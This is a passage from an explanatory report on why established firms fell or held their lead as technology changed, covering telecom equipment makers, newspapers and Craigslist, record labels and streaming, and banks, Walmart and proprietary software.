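Cisco tried to make that move in the late 1990s but was badly equipped for it. Contract manufacturers made its products, and independent resellers sold many of them. Carpenter and Lazonick argue that telephone companies wanted a supplier that controlled its own manufacturing and worked with them directly. After the market fell in 2001, Cisco wound down nearly $10 billion of investments in equipment for fibre networks. It spent $152.3 billion buying back its own shares over the next 21 years, and the two economists blame the buybacks for its weak position with telephone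 companies. But Cisco had other uses for the money, and it is far from certain that more research would have won over customers who already had trusted suppliers.

### The boom and the collapse

AT&T made Lucent a separate company in 1996 so that the regional Bells would not have to buy their equipment from a competitor. The internet helped Lucent at first. *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010) attributes the company's growth mainly to its "incumbent's advantage" in equipment for dial-up connections. People reached the internet by making a telephone call and often stayed connected for hours, so telephone companies needed more of the equipment that Lucent already made.

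Lucent was still the world's largest equipment maker in 1998. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts its equipment revenue that year at $26.8 billion, compared with $17.3 billion for Nortel and $8.4 billion for Cisco.

| Year | Lucent's revenue | Nortel's revenue | Cisco's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $38.3 billion | About $22 billion | About $12 billion |
| 2002 | About $12 billion | About $11 billion | About $19 billion |
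| 2005 | $9.4 billion | About $10.5 billion | $24.8 billion |
| 2006 | $8.8 billion | About $11 billion | $28.5 billion |

Lucent had 153,000 employees in 1999 and 29,800 in 2006. On 1 December 2006 it became a subsidiary of Alcatel, which was by then almost twice its size. Nortel's workforce fell from about 95,000 in 2000 to about 30,000 at the end of 2008. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 14 January 2009, a day before a $107 million interest payment was due, according to OBJ's *Nortel did not need to die* (2019).

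The table exaggerates Lucent's decline, because Lucent spun off two businesses after 1999. One of them, the office telephone maker Avaya, had revenue of $4.9 billion in 2005, according to CNNMoney. Adding that to Lucent's own revenue gives $14.3 billion, still 63 percent less than in 1999.

### Weighing the causes

The end of the investment boom best explains the timing and size of the fall. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 encouraged new companies to compete for local telephone customers, and by the end of 1999 they had raised $82 billion. The telecommunications industry's annual investment rose from $56 billion in 1997 to $120 billion in 2000. American Affairs reports that the new companies accounted for half of Lucent's sales to telephone companies. When they failed, Lucent lost much of that business at about the time its older customers were also cutting back.

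Loans to customers made this worse but were too small to be the main cause. By 2000 Lucent had lent customers $1.5 billion and Nortel $1.4 billion, and Nortel sometimes offered to lend as much as 130 percent of the purchase price. Lucent lost $16.1 billion in 2001, more than ten times what it had lent. The loans did more harm by hiding how little some customers could afford.

Both companies also spent heavily on acquisitions to catch up with the internet. Lucent paid more than $20 billion for Ascend Communications, and Nortel paid $9.1 billion for Bay Networks. Peter Chapman, who had worked in Nortel's technology department, told Henderson (2014, *Report cites culture of arrogance*) that Nortel had recognised the importance of internet technology but did not start developing products in time. It then needed products quickly, so it bought companies that had them. New technology therefore weakened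 Nortel before Cisco had taken many of its customers, because managers paid very high prices to acquire it at the top of the market.

Accounting failures hurt Nortel mainly by preventing a recovery. Its revenue had already fallen by almost two-thirds when it announced its first major restatement in 2003. The University of Ottawa's *Key lessons learned from the demise of Nortel* (2014) summarises a three-year study of the company in which Chapman took part. The researchers interviewed most of Nortel's major customers and 48 percent of the officers who had served since 1997. They found that restatements and investigations preoccupied the board and senior managers from 2001 to 2006.

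Customers began to doubt that Nortel would survive, and called this doubt the "black cloud". A telephone company keeps an exchange for many years and needs the maker to repair and update it. In the 1980s this dependence had kept buyers with their suppliers, but it became a reason to leave once a supplier looked likely to fail. By 2008 British Telecom, Vodafone, Verizon and T-Mobile had placed new wireless orders with other suppliers.

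The customers' accounts are probably the study's strongest evidence, because their later purchases match what they told the researchers. Former engineers had more reason to blame management than customers did. Henderson also reports that Nortel released no new products between 2002 and 2009, which is hard to reconcile with the award-winning optical equipment the same article mentions.

Nortel's technology still had value. MacKinnon, Chapman and Calof, who worked on the Ottawa research, found that the buyers of its divisions recovered their costs in less than two years. The buyers paid low bankruptcy prices, so this does not prove that Nortel could have earned enough to survive. But it makes it unlikely that outdated products were the main cause of its failure.

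American Affairs gives much more weight to Huawei, arguing that Nortel, and possibly Lucent, would still exist without it. Huawei grew out of the earlier change to digital exchanges. China made foreign companies share their technology with local partners in return for access to its market, and ITT's Belgian subsidiary supplied System 12. Chinese engineers developed their own digital exchange in 1991, and Huawei hired some of the people who worked on it. The government also protected the home market, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, admitted in 2002 that the company would not have survived otherwise.

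Huawei was too small abroad to have caused the crash of 2001 and 2002, but it was a growing problem afterwards, when Lucent and Nortel needed new orders and had little money for research. Ericsson faced the same competition and survived, so Huawei's rise was not enough by itself to bring down an established maker.

### Similar firms, different results

Western Electric and Northern Telecom survived the change to digital exchanges, but their successors failed during the change to routers, partly because the router was the more disruptive technology. A digital exchange did the same job as a mechanical one for the same buyer, while a router belonged to a different kind of network that eventually did not need local exchanges.

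But the makers' customers and finances had also changed. In 1980 Western Electric sold to other parts of its own company. By 2000 Lucent was an independent firm whose managers had promised investors fast growth, and many of its customers were start-ups using borrowed money. Comparing the two periods cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the technology.

Lucent and Ericsson both faced the internet and the fall in investment during the crash. Ericsson's sales fell 45 percent between 1999 and 2003, while Lucent's fell 78 percent, partly because of its spin-offs. American Affairs credits Ericsson's long-term owners, a Swedish bank and the Wallenberg family, who accepted losses to protect its research. Ericsson's sales fell 49 percent from 2001 to 2003, but it cut its research staff by only 34 percent.

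Ericsson also sold more to established European telephone companies and had a very strong position in mobile networks. Larsson says in *Revolution in technology*, a company history, that Ericsson was the only maker to supply equipment for every mobile standard then in use. It was therefore selling to the part of the industry that was still growing. This probably helped Ericsson at least as much as having patient owners, since their patience would have done little for a company that made only local exchanges.

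Established makers still supply most telephone networks, but there are far fewer of them. Nokia was the seventh-largest equipment maker in 1998, and by 2016 it had absorbed the network businesses of four of the six companies ahead of it: Lucent, Alcatel, Motorola and Siemens. According to Carpenter and Lazonick, Ericsson and Nokia each had about 20 percent of the market outside China in 2021, Huawei had 18 percent, and Cisco was fourth.

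## Newspapers and record companies after the web

Lucent and Nortel made the equipment that carried data. Newspapers and record companies had a different problem, because their articles, advertisements and songs could be sent as data. Once customers had internet connections, they no longer needed the printed page or the disc.

After inflation, American newspapers' advertising revenue fell by 88 percent between 2000 and 2022, and most of the leading newspaper companies shrank too. American revenue from recorded music fell by two-thirds between 1999 and 2014 and has since recovered just under half of that loss. The largest record companies of the 1990s, or the firms that bought them, still lead the industry.

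### How advertising paid for the news

American newspapers had three groups of customers for the same paper. Readers bought copies, businesses bought display advertisements beside the articles, and individuals and employers bought classified advertisements, which were short listings of jobs, homes and used cars. In 2000 newspapers earned $48.7 billion from advertising and $10.5 billion from readers, according to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023). Classified advertisements made up about 40 percent of the advertising revenue, according to Djourelova, Durante and Martin's *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (2021).

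Newspapers kept the cover price low because every extra reader made the advertising space more valuable. Seamans and Zhu (2011), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, set out a model of this, which a simpler version can illustrate. Suppose that the most each reader would pay for a copy is spread evenly between nothing and $1, that each reader brings in *a* dollars of advertising profit, and that printing costs nothing. The most profitable price is then

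*p* = (1 − *a*)/2.

If each reader brings in 50 cents of advertising, a newspaper's most profitable price is 25 cents, and three-quarters of potential readers buy it. If a free website takes some of the classified advertisements and advertising revenue falls to 40 cents per reader, the most profitable price rises to 30 cents and only 70 percent buy. Display advertisers then pay less too because they reach fewer people, even though they have no use for the website themselves.

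The package lasted as long as local employers had few other ways to reach local readers. The web unbundled it by letting customers get each part from a different supplier. Monster.com listed jobs, eBay sold second-hand goods, and blogs and Google News gave people something to read, all without having to pay for a local newsroom.

### Craigslist's arrival, city by city

Craigslist began in 1995 as an e-mail list that Craig Newmark sent to friends around San Francisco. It became a website in 1996, opened in nine more American cities in 2000 and had 331 local sites by 2008. Most of its advertisements were free.

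Craigslist expanded slowly, reaching different counties in different years, so Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu could compare newspapers before and after it arrived. Monster.com and eBay reached the whole country at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects from everything else that happened to newspapers in those years.

They also compared newspapers that had a manager for classified advertising, which suggested that they relied on it heavily, with newspapers that did not. The estimated effect is the change at papers with such a manager after Craigslist arrived, minus the change at the others. If classified prices fell by 22 percent at the first group and 2 percent at the second, the estimated effect of Craigslist would be a drop of about 20 percentage points. The calculation also removes permanent differences between newspapers and nationwide changes in a given year.

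Seamans summarised the final results in *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*.

| Effect on newspapers that relied on classifieds | 2011 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a classified advertisement | −18.5% | −20.7% |
| Subscription price | +3.6% | +3.3% |
| Circulation | −5.7% | −4.4% |
| Price of a display advertisement | −3.5% | −3.1% |

All four changes are in the direction the model predicts. The comparison would mislead if Craigslist had chosen cities where newspapers were already in trouble, so the draft tests for this. Population, education and the share of renters predicted where Craigslist went, but the newspapers' own characteristics did not. Newspapers also showed no unusual price changes before Craigslist entered their areas.

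Djourelova and her co-authors studied more than 1,500 newspapers from 1995 to 2010 and agree that Craigslist reduced their readership, but find no significant rise in subscription prices. In their account, newspapers cut staff, news coverage became thinner and readers left. Papers that relied on classifieds lost about 14 percent of their jobs, and the editorial cuts fell most heavily on editors covering politics. Surveys support this explanation, because the people who stopped reading were mostly those likely to be interested in the news, and interest in classified advertisements did not affect whether people stopped. They also found no significant effect on the number of newspapers, so a count of closures would not have shown the staff cuts or the loss of readers.

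Very little of the money that newspapers lost went to Craigslist, so its sales greatly understated the threat it posed to them. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, the published version of Seamans and Zhu's paper, estimates that advertisers saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. One outside source estimated Craigslist's 2009 revenue at about $150 million and thought the company could have earned at least $1 billion if it had tried.

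But $5 billion is little more than 1 percent of what newspapers earned from advertising in those eight years. Craigslist was probably not the largest cause, though it was the one economists could measure most cleanly.

### Advertising and newsrooms since 2000

Newspaper advertising peaked five years earlier in inflation-adjusted dollars than in unadjusted dollars, according to Pew's figures and the price index in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*.

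| Year | Advertising revenue | In 2022 dollars | Revenue from readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $48.7 billion | $82.7 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 2005 | $49.4 billion | $74.1 billion | $10.7 billion |
| 2009 | $27.6 billion | $37.6 billion | $10.1 billion |
| 2015 | $20.4 billion | $25.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 2022 | $9.8 billion | $9.8 billion | $11.6 billion |

Newspaper advertising revenue was at a record high in 2005, but after inflation it was a tenth lower than in 2000. The recession then made the decline much worse, and revenue fell by 27 percent in 2009 alone. It kept falling in most years after the economy recovered, so the recession cannot be the main cause of the decline over the whole period.

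Newspapers sold advertisements on their own websites, but their digital advertising revenue barely grew, from about $4.6 billion in 2011 to $4.7 billion in 2022. Its share of their total advertising revenue rose from 17 percent to 48 percent over the same period, almost entirely because print advertising collapsed. Google and Facebook took much of the growth in online advertising, since they could offer advertisers a far larger audience and more information about it.

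Tow Center's *By the Numbers Essential Data on the Newspaper Industry, 2007-2016* reports that newsroom staff fell by less than 4 percent in 2008 and by 14 percent in 2009. Newspaper newsroom jobs fell from roughly 71,000 in 2008 to about 31,000 in 2020, according to Pew figures quoted in InDepthNH's *Among the Latest Cost-Cutting Moves*.

Other kinds of news organisations replaced only some of the lost newspaper jobs. Pew Research Center's *U.S. newsroom employment has fallen 26% since 2008* counts about 114,000 newsroom jobs in 2008 across newspapers, broadcasting, cable and digital publishers. Together, the two sets of figures imply that other news employers added about 10,000 jobs by 2020, while newspapers cut 40,000.

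Size did not protect the leading newspaper companies. Tribune, owner of the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times*, filed for bankruptcy in December 2008, and McClatchy followed in February 2020. In 2019 the owner of GateHouse, a rival chain, bought Gannett, the publisher of *USA Today*, and took the Gannett name, as SBC had done with AT&T. These companies declined because the newspaper market shrank, not because a new newspaper company overtook them.

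Pew has based its figures since 2013 on publicly traded newspaper companies, of which only four remained in 2022. Those four owned about 300 daily papers, so the trend at small family-owned papers may have been somewhat different.

### The New York Times and its subscribers

In March 2011 the *New York Times* began charging people who read more than a set number of articles a month on its website. By 2012 the company was earning more from readers than from advertisers. In 2024 subscriptions brought in about $1.8 billion of its $2.6 billion revenue. It had about 12.3 million subscribers in September 2025, more than 11 million of them digital only.

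National weekday newspaper circulation fell by 8 percent in 2022 on the usual industry count, which leaves out many digital subscribers to the *Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. When Pew added the digital subscribers that the two companies report, circulation rose by 12 percent.

The *Times* recovered partly by building another bundle. It offers a subscription that combines news with puzzles, recipes, product reviews and The Athletic, a sports site it bought in 2022. Most of the bundle's funding now comes from readers instead of advertisers.

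Few local papers could copy the *Times*. An investigation costs the same to report whether a thousand people read it or ten million, and the *Times* can sell online to the whole country. As in Sutton's account of computers, a bigger market lets the leader spend more on quality. A paper in a city of 200,000 cannot spread its costs as widely, and its readers may already subscribe to a national title. Many papers had also cut the reporting they would now have to sell. Average monthly unique visitors to the top 50 papers fell by about a fifth in both 2021 and 2022, before AI answers could have taken much of their traffic.

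### File sharing

A compact disc (CD) holds sound as numbers, just as a digital telephone exchange handles speech, but with much more detail. It uses 44,100 samples a second for each of two channels, with 16 bits per sample:

44,100 × 16 × 2 ≈ 1.4 million bits per second.

A four-minute song on a CD takes up about 42 megabytes. Sending it over the fastest dial-up modem of the late 1990s, which ran at 56 kbit/s, would have taken about 100 minutes. The MP3 format discards detail that most listeners cannot hear and could reduce the song to about 4 megabytes, cutting the sending time to about nine minutes. CDs had no copy protection, so anyone with a computer could make an MP3 from one.

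Napster appeared in 1999. Its central computers kept only a list of which users had which songs, and the songs passed directly from one user's computer to another's. Record companies sued, and Napster closed its service in July 2001 under a court order. Programs without a central list soon replaced it and were harder to shut down. Stereophile's *Won't Get Fooled Again* recounts that the industry then sued its own customers, including elderly women and small children.

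People were still interested in music, and they spent more on concerts, whose tickets are hard to copy. *Music as a Capital Asset* reports that CD sales fell by almost half between 2000 and 2007, adjusted for inflation, while concert revenue, not adjusted for inflation, more than doubled from its 2000 level.

### Downloads

Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003 and sold songs for about a dollar each. This gave people a legal way to buy music online, but it also let them buy single songs instead of whole albums. A customer who wanted three songs from a $15 CD could now pay $3, so the industry lost 80 percent of the revenue from that sale even without piracy.

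Industry revenue kept falling after iTunes launched. In 2015, as Apple prepared its own streaming service, Music Business Worldwide's *Dear Apple, any chance you could help get us out of this* put the decline since the iTunes launch at almost $10 billion after inflation. File sharing continued throughout, so this figure does not show how much of the loss came from selling single songs. It does show that offering a legal alternative was not enough to stop the decline.

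Downloads themselves then declined, from 43 percent of American recorded-music revenue in 2012 to 2 percent by 2024, according to the *2024 Year-End Revenue Report* (Bass, 2025) from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the American record companies' trade body.

### Streaming

A streaming service gives listeners access to nearly all commercially released music for a monthly fee, or free with advertisements. Spotify launched in 2008 and came to the United States in 2011. These services need permission from the owners of the recordings and pay them much of their revenue in return. In 2015 Music Business Worldwide expected 58 percent of Apple's music subscription revenue to go to the record industry.

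Streaming bundled songs again, in far larger numbers than an album did. In 2024 Americans held 100 million full subscriptions, which brought in $10.7 billion, or about $107 each. At $15 per CD, $107 would buy seven CDs, or fewer than four if CD prices had risen with inflation since 1999. The industry gets less from a subscriber than it once got from someone who bought a CD every month, but subscribers who would once have bought CDs only occasionally now pay all year.

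Streaming revenue overtook CD sales in 2014, according to Fortune's *Digital music sales hit an all-time high of $4.51 billion* (2015). In 2016, streaming provided more than half of the industry's revenue, and total revenue rose 11.4 percent, the biggest gain since 1998 (Fortune, 2017).

### What record companies lost and recovered

The table below shows the RIAA's estimates of the retail value of American recorded music sales for 1999 to 2024. The middle column gives the values as reported, and the last column adjusts them for inflation.

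| Year | Revenue | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $14.6 billion | $27.5 billion |
| 2014 | $7.0 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 2016 | $7.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| 2020 | $12.2 billion | $14.8 billion |
| 2021 | $15.0 billion | $17.4 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion |

After inflation, the record industry's revenue fell by two-thirds between 1999 and 2014, and it was very slightly lower in 2015. The often-cited loss of one-half is correct without adjusting for inflation. RIAA's *2021 Year-End Music Industry Revenue Report* (2022) reported that revenue had passed its 1999 peak but was still 37 percent below it after inflation. The gap was almost the same in 2024.

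The RIAA has since switched to wholesale values, the money that reaches record companies and other rights holders, so its latest figure is not comparable with those in the table. The RIAA's *Year End Revenue 2025* (2026) puts wholesale revenue at $11.5 billion, 82 percent of it from streaming. That was up 3.1 percent in a year when prices rose by 2.6 percent. According to the RIAA, wholesale revenue was $4.86 billion in 2014, so it grew by about 75 percent after inflation between 2014 and 2025.

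Worldwide revenue followed a similar course. *Global Music Report 2026* (2026), from the international trade body IFPI, puts it at $31.7 billion in 2025, the eleventh consecutive year of growth. *Global Music Business Revenues Fall Below $15 Billion, According to IFPI Report* (Nicholson, 2015) gives IFPI's figures at the time as about $26.6 billion for 1999, the peak, and $14.97 billion for 2014. On those figures, revenue in 2025 was 38 percent below the peak after adjusting for American inflation. IFPI has since revised the 2014 figure down to $13.1 billion, as Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026* shows. If the 1999 figure needs the same proportional revision, the gap is about 30 percent.

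### From five major companies to three

Universal, Sony, Warner, BMG and EMI dominated recorded music in 1999. Sony and BMG combined their record businesses in 2004, and Universal bought most of EMI's in 2012. By trade estimates, the five majors had roughly three-quarters of world sales around 2000, and the remaining three have had roughly two-thirds in recent years. The majors as a group lost some share to independent companies, but the average major's share grew from about 15 percent to about 22 percent.

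These shares are approximate. The majors also distribute music that independent companies own, and their share is several percentage points higher when that music is counted by distributor rather than by owner.

The companies that sold music to the public changed repeatedly. Record shops lost customers to iTunes, and iTunes lost them to Spotify and to Apple's own streaming service. The major record companies supplied all of these sellers, and a new seller could not easily do without their recordings of artists such as the Beatles and Michael Jackson.

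### Did owning the catalogues protect them?

The usual explanation is that record companies controlled recordings that newcomers had to license. IFPI's report describes this advantage as the ability to negotiate backed by the "power of refusal". Customers notice when a service lacks one major label's recordings, so each major can demand good terms. Old recordings also keep selling. *Music as a Capital Asset* estimates that all the original music in existence in 2002 was worth $34 billion.

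Newspapers owned copyrights too, but these protected them much less. A rival may report the same facts in its own words, and most articles lose their value within days. More importantly, newspapers earned much of their money from classified advertisements, which they didn't own. Advertisers could post these on Craigslist instead, and Craigslist needed nothing from a newspaper's archive. So copyright helps an incumbent only if the newcomer's customers want the copyrighted material.

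Even in music, ownership did not protect revenue. The major record companies had the same legal rights in 2014 as in 1999, plus another fifteen years of recordings, but the industry's American revenue had fallen by two-thirds. Napster's users copied music without a licence. The power to refuse a licence became valuable again once there were services that needed one to operate and were convenient enough for people to pay for. Record companies did not invent those services, although their lawsuits against unlicensed ones probably helped.

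EMI is harder to explain this way. The company, which Teece describes losing the market for CAT scanners, also owned one of the best music catalogues in the world, including the Beatles' recordings. Terra Firma, a private equity firm, borrowed heavily to buy EMI in 2007. Revenue kept falling, and in 2011 its lender, Citigroup, took control and then sold it in parts. The catalogue kept its value for Universal and for Warner, which bought some of the labels that regulators made Universal give up, but EMI disappeared because its owner had borrowed too much to wait for streaming.

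Catalogues also explain less about new music. A musician can now record at home and reach every streaming service through an independent distributor, without a major's factories or access to record shops. The majors still offer money and promotion, and IFPI says record companies spent $8.1 billion on finding artists and on marketing in 2024. But they have had to pay more for talent, with artists' share of revenue at the three largest companies rising from 31 percent in 2016 to 35.5 percent in 2024.

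## Banks and retailers that computing made stronger

The major record companies continued to dominate an industry that had lost much of its income. Large American banks did better and gained market share. Walmart's computer systems helped it overtake Sears and Kmart and later helped protect its lead.

Banks and shops use computing rather than sell it, so cheaper computing cut their costs without giving customers a substitute for loans or groceries.

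### Cash machines, cards and customer records

A network of cash machines needs a central computer and software, which cost about the same for fifty machines as for five thousand. If they cost $20 million a year, a bank that handles 200 million withdrawals a year pays 10 cents per withdrawal, while a bank that handles 10 million pays $2. Customers also preferred a bank with machines near both home and work. Citibank used this advantage in New York, where it installed machines across its branches in 1977. In the mid-1980s several of its rivals linked their machines into a shared network called NYCE, which let a small bank offer its customers far more machines than it owned.

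Small banks can also issue credit cards without running their own computer centres. Bank of America launched a credit card in California in 1958 and later licensed it to other banks, which was the beginning of Visa. Specialist companies now process card payments for many small banks and charge by the transaction, though large banks still pay less per payment. In Teece's terms, processing is a complementary asset that a bank can hire.

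Customer records are harder to share or rent. Bessen says big banks use records of people's spending to tailor credit cards and home equity loans (loans secured on a house) to each borrower, and to decide who gets an offer. Four of them used this approach to expand consumer lending and displaced hundreds of smaller banks in credit cards.

Better records help the bank that has them and hurt its competitors. Suppose 100 people want a card, and five of them will default. A bank earns $100 from each customer who repays and loses $2,000 on each who defaults, so a bank that accepts everyone loses $500. Now suppose a large bank uses its records to identify 20 risky applicants, including four of the five defaulters. It refuses those 20 and makes $5,900 on the rest. If a small bank cannot tell which applicants are risky and lends to the 20 the large bank refused, it loses $6,400.

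Not all the early winners from this kind of analysis were established leaders. Signet, a regional bank in Virginia, spun off its card business as Capital One in the mid-1990s. Capital One tested different offers on different groups of customers and became one of the country's largest card lenders.

Financial start-ups have since had more trouble displacing banks. Bessen partly blames the large banks, which have made it hard for customers to move their data elsewhere.

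### How much safer the top banks became

In Bessen's figures, 14.9 percent of leading banks dropped out of the top four over four years in the 1990s, compared with 10.1 percent in the 2010s. The annual rate fell from about 4.0 to 2.6 percent. At the earlier rate, half the leaders would drop out in about 17 years, and at the later rate in about 26.

These numbers support a modest claim. An industry with four leaders provides only 40 yearly observations in a decade. If banking is a single industry in the data, displacements fell from roughly six in the 1990s to four in the 2010s. Banking also started out more stable than most industries, and its recent displacement rate is close to the national average.

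In 1994 Congress made it much easier for banks to operate across state lines. NationsBank bought BankAmerica in 1998 and took its name, JPMorgan Chase bought Bank One in 2004, and JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo each bought troubled rivals in 2008. Bessen (2022), in *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000*, rejects mergers as an explanation for the national trend because leading firms have made acquisitions less often since the late 1990s. But a few very large purchases can matter more than many small ones, and in banking they probably explain much of the rise in the top four banks' market share, from 14 percent in 1997 to 20 percent by 2023. Computing made those mergers more useful, since a bank can serve customers across the country only if its branches share their records.

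### Walmart's stock systems

Walmart and Kmart opened their first stores in 1962, when Sears was the country's leading retailer. Walmart entered the market indirectly, growing mainly in small towns that the big chains had neglected. In the year to January 1991, its sales reached about $32.6 billion, and it passed Kmart and Sears to become the largest American retailer.

Bessen explains Walmart's advantage through a problem that the economist Friedrich Hayek described in 1945. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among many people, so a central planner cannot gather it all. Shops face this problem on a smaller scale. An independent shopkeeper knows local tastes but has to learn by experience which manufacturers make good products, and each mistake leaves her with unsold stock. She can offer a narrow range of goods she trusts or a wider range of uncertain quality.

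A traditional chain spreads the cost of this learning over all its stores. If a kettle sells badly or customers return it, head office stops ordering it for every store. But the chain stocks much the same goods everywhere to keep costs down, and it is slow to notice when customers in one town want something different.

Walmart's systems made it easier to combine central buying with local knowledge. Scanners recorded each item as a customer bought it, and from 1987 a satellite network carried data between the stores and headquarters in Arkansas. Headquarters could see what was selling and share that information with other stores, while store managers adjusted their own stock to local demand. Warehouses and lorries then had to deliver a different mix of goods to each store. Walmart stores came to carry more than 100,000 items each, far more than traditional department stores.

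Software made this variety practical because programmers could write the code in separate parts. Adding a product to a well-designed stock system requires little new code, whereas each product added to a system that relies on paper forms and buyers' memories gives someone more work every week.

Sears and Kmart could buy scanners and computers too, so the equipment alone cannot explain why they fell behind. In 2000 Kmart announced it would spend about $1.4 billion on its systems, but it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Bessen argues that competitors struggle to copy such systems because the software works only with the right data, equipment and organisation. Walmart's managers had spent years learning to run stores with these systems. Walmart also had cheap sites and low labour costs, so comparing it with Kmart cannot show how much of its advantage came from software.

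Kmart bought Sears in 2005, and the combined company filed for bankruptcy in 2018. Walmart has been the leading general-merchandise retailer since the 1990s. Its most serious new rival, Amazon, started by selling books online and built inventory systems that handle about ten times as many products as Walmart's.

### Turnover in the top four across industries

In *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) examined whether other industries had followed the same course. They measured turnover among each industry's top four firms by sales and found that displacement rose for several decades after 1970, then fell sharply from 2000. According to Bessen, the rate fell from over 20 percent to around 10 percent.

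Summaries of the study differ on the period these percentages cover. Michel writes of annual displacements, but Bessen and colleagues describe their chart as the chance that a top-four firm is no longer a leader four years later. The four-year reading is almost certainly right. If 20 percent of leaders lost their places every year, 59 percent would be gone after four years, and banks, whose 14.9 percent Bessen calls a four-year rate, would have been about four times as stable as the average industry. "Annual" probably means the researchers repeated the calculation for each year.

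Bessen's 2022 book, *The New Goliaths*, reports the same trend. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) lists the book's two data sources as Compustat, which contains the accounts of listed companies, and NETS, which also covers private businesses. NETS goes back only to about 1990, so evidence for the earlier rise in displacement probably comes mainly from listed companies, which makes the rise somewhat less certain than the later fall. Michel reports that turnover among the 100 largest firms followed a similar pattern, rising and then dropping to levels last seen in the 1970s.

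Successful challengers have also grown more slowly. Bessen reports that since 2000, firms with a given level of productivity have grown only half as fast as equally productive firms did in the 1980s and 1990s. A firm with half the leader's sales catches up in about seven years if it grows 10 percent a year faster than the leader. If it grows only 5 percent faster, it needs about 14 years, which gives the leader twice as long to respond.

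### Software that firms write for themselves

Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the fall in displacement to proprietary software, which large firms write or commission for their own use. Walmart does not sell its stock system to Kmart, whereas any company can buy a spreadsheet. This difference may explain why computing first increased turnover and later reduced it. Cheap personal computers and packaged programs helped small firms compete, while the proprietary systems that leading firms began building on a large scale around 2000 mostly helped those firms.

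Bessen (2021) reports in *Unlocking Frontier Technology* that American firms spent $234 billion on custom and own-use software in 2019, nearly as much as they invested in industrial equipment other than information technology. He later gave a figure of about $240 billion a year, up from $19 billion in 1985, which is roughly a fivefold increase after inflation. The top four firms in each industry have increased their investment in this software eightfold since 2000, far more than the firms ranked just below them.

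Most of these companies are not technology firms. Industries such as software publishing and internet search employ only about 4 percent of software developers. Using the 2012 census of American businesses, Bessen classed an industry as software-intensive if it employed more than 5,000 developers or if developers made up over 2 percent of its workforce. He left out industries whose main product was software. By this rough test, 45 percent of industries were software-intensive, and they earned 71 percent of all revenue.

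Software protects large firms partly because they can spread its fixed cost over more sales. De Ridder (2019), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, models software as raising a firm's fixed costs and lowering the cost of each extra sale. Suppose a stock system costs $100 million a year and saves 50 cents on every item sold. A chain that sells a billion items gains $400 million a year, but one that sells 100 million items loses $50 million. The smaller chain is better off without the system, even though each sale then costs it more. In De Ridder's model, this disadvantage discourages new firms from entering. Productivity rises at first, as efficient firms adopt the software, and later grows more slowly.

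Large fixed costs have discouraged newcomers before. The New York Journal of Books' critical review of Bessen's *The New Goliaths* points out that once General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated the American car industry, almost no one entered it until foreign makers arrived. The review also argues that retail chains served customers much better than the small shops they replaced. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) shows that the largest American companies have increased their share of business for a century, so software cannot have started the trend. But concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and faster in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. This fits Bessen's argument reasonably well, since computers have changed how shops and banks handle information more than they have changed how mines dig coal.

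### The case for a causal link

Leading firms may have become secure because they invested in software, or they may have invested because they were already secure and had money to spend. Bessen and colleagues try to rule out other causes by comparing the top four firms with the next tier. A good explanation should involve something that changed for the leaders, relative to their rivals, around the time displacement began to fall.

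The gap in software spending grew rapidly around 2000, just as displacement started to fall. The gaps in lobbying, research spending and economies of scale did not change at the right time to explain the fall. Acquisitions do not match the timing either. According to Michel, acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and then stayed fairly steady at an average of 0.6 a year.

The researchers also used a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its capital and labour. They included physical equipment, software and other investments separately to estimate how each was related to a firm's chance of keeping its position. Studying individual firms matters here because an industry average can hide large differences between a leader and its rivals. Of these investments, software was most clearly associated with leaders keeping their position and fewer challengers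 overtaking them.

One result, contrary to the usual view of market power, was that firms with higher markups (prices further above their costs) faced more displacement. A firm can earn high margins because it has a good new product, and those margins give rivals a strong reason to attack, so high profits are a poor sign that a leader is safe.

Timing and correlation still cannot show which way the influence runs. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2017) addresses this with instrumental variables. The method requires something that affects how much software an industry uses but has no other connection to its leaders' market share. Suppose some industries adopted computers early only because more of their staff already worked at desks. If those industries later became more concentrated, the leaders' earlier success could not have caused the difference. The method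 fails if desk work encouraged concentration in some other way. Using this method, Bessen found that proprietary software was strongly linked to rising concentration and accounted for much of the increase.

Concentration differs from displacement. An industry's top four firms can increase their combined share even as challengers replace some of them, or hold the same share for decades without a newcomer joining them. Bessen and colleagues say the link between software and the fall in displacement also "appears" to be causal. Their evidence makes software a better explanation than mergers or lobbying, but the size of its effect is less certain than the fall itself.

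### Losing profit without losing rank

Kakhbod and colleagues approach the same problem from the challenger's side, with their comparison of companies' annual reports and other firms' patents. A language model summarises both, and a second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. A company's exposure to other firms' inventions is then

exposure = sum over other firms of (similarity × value of their patents).

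Suppose one firm's patents have a value of 5 and a similarity of 0.8 to a company's technology, while another firm's have a value of 10 and a similarity of 0.3. The first firm's patents add 4 to the company's exposure and the second's add 3. The first add more, despite being less valuable, because they are closer to what the company does.

The researchers calculate exposure separately for the technologies a company sells and those it uses internally. A rival's better product takes away customers, while a better production method can raise the cost of the specialised workers a company needs. The two measures move almost exactly together, so the researchers combine them. As exposure rises, revenue, market share, employment and profit growth all fall. For a rise of one standard deviation in exposure, profit growth falls by about 11 percent after one year and 29 percent after five.

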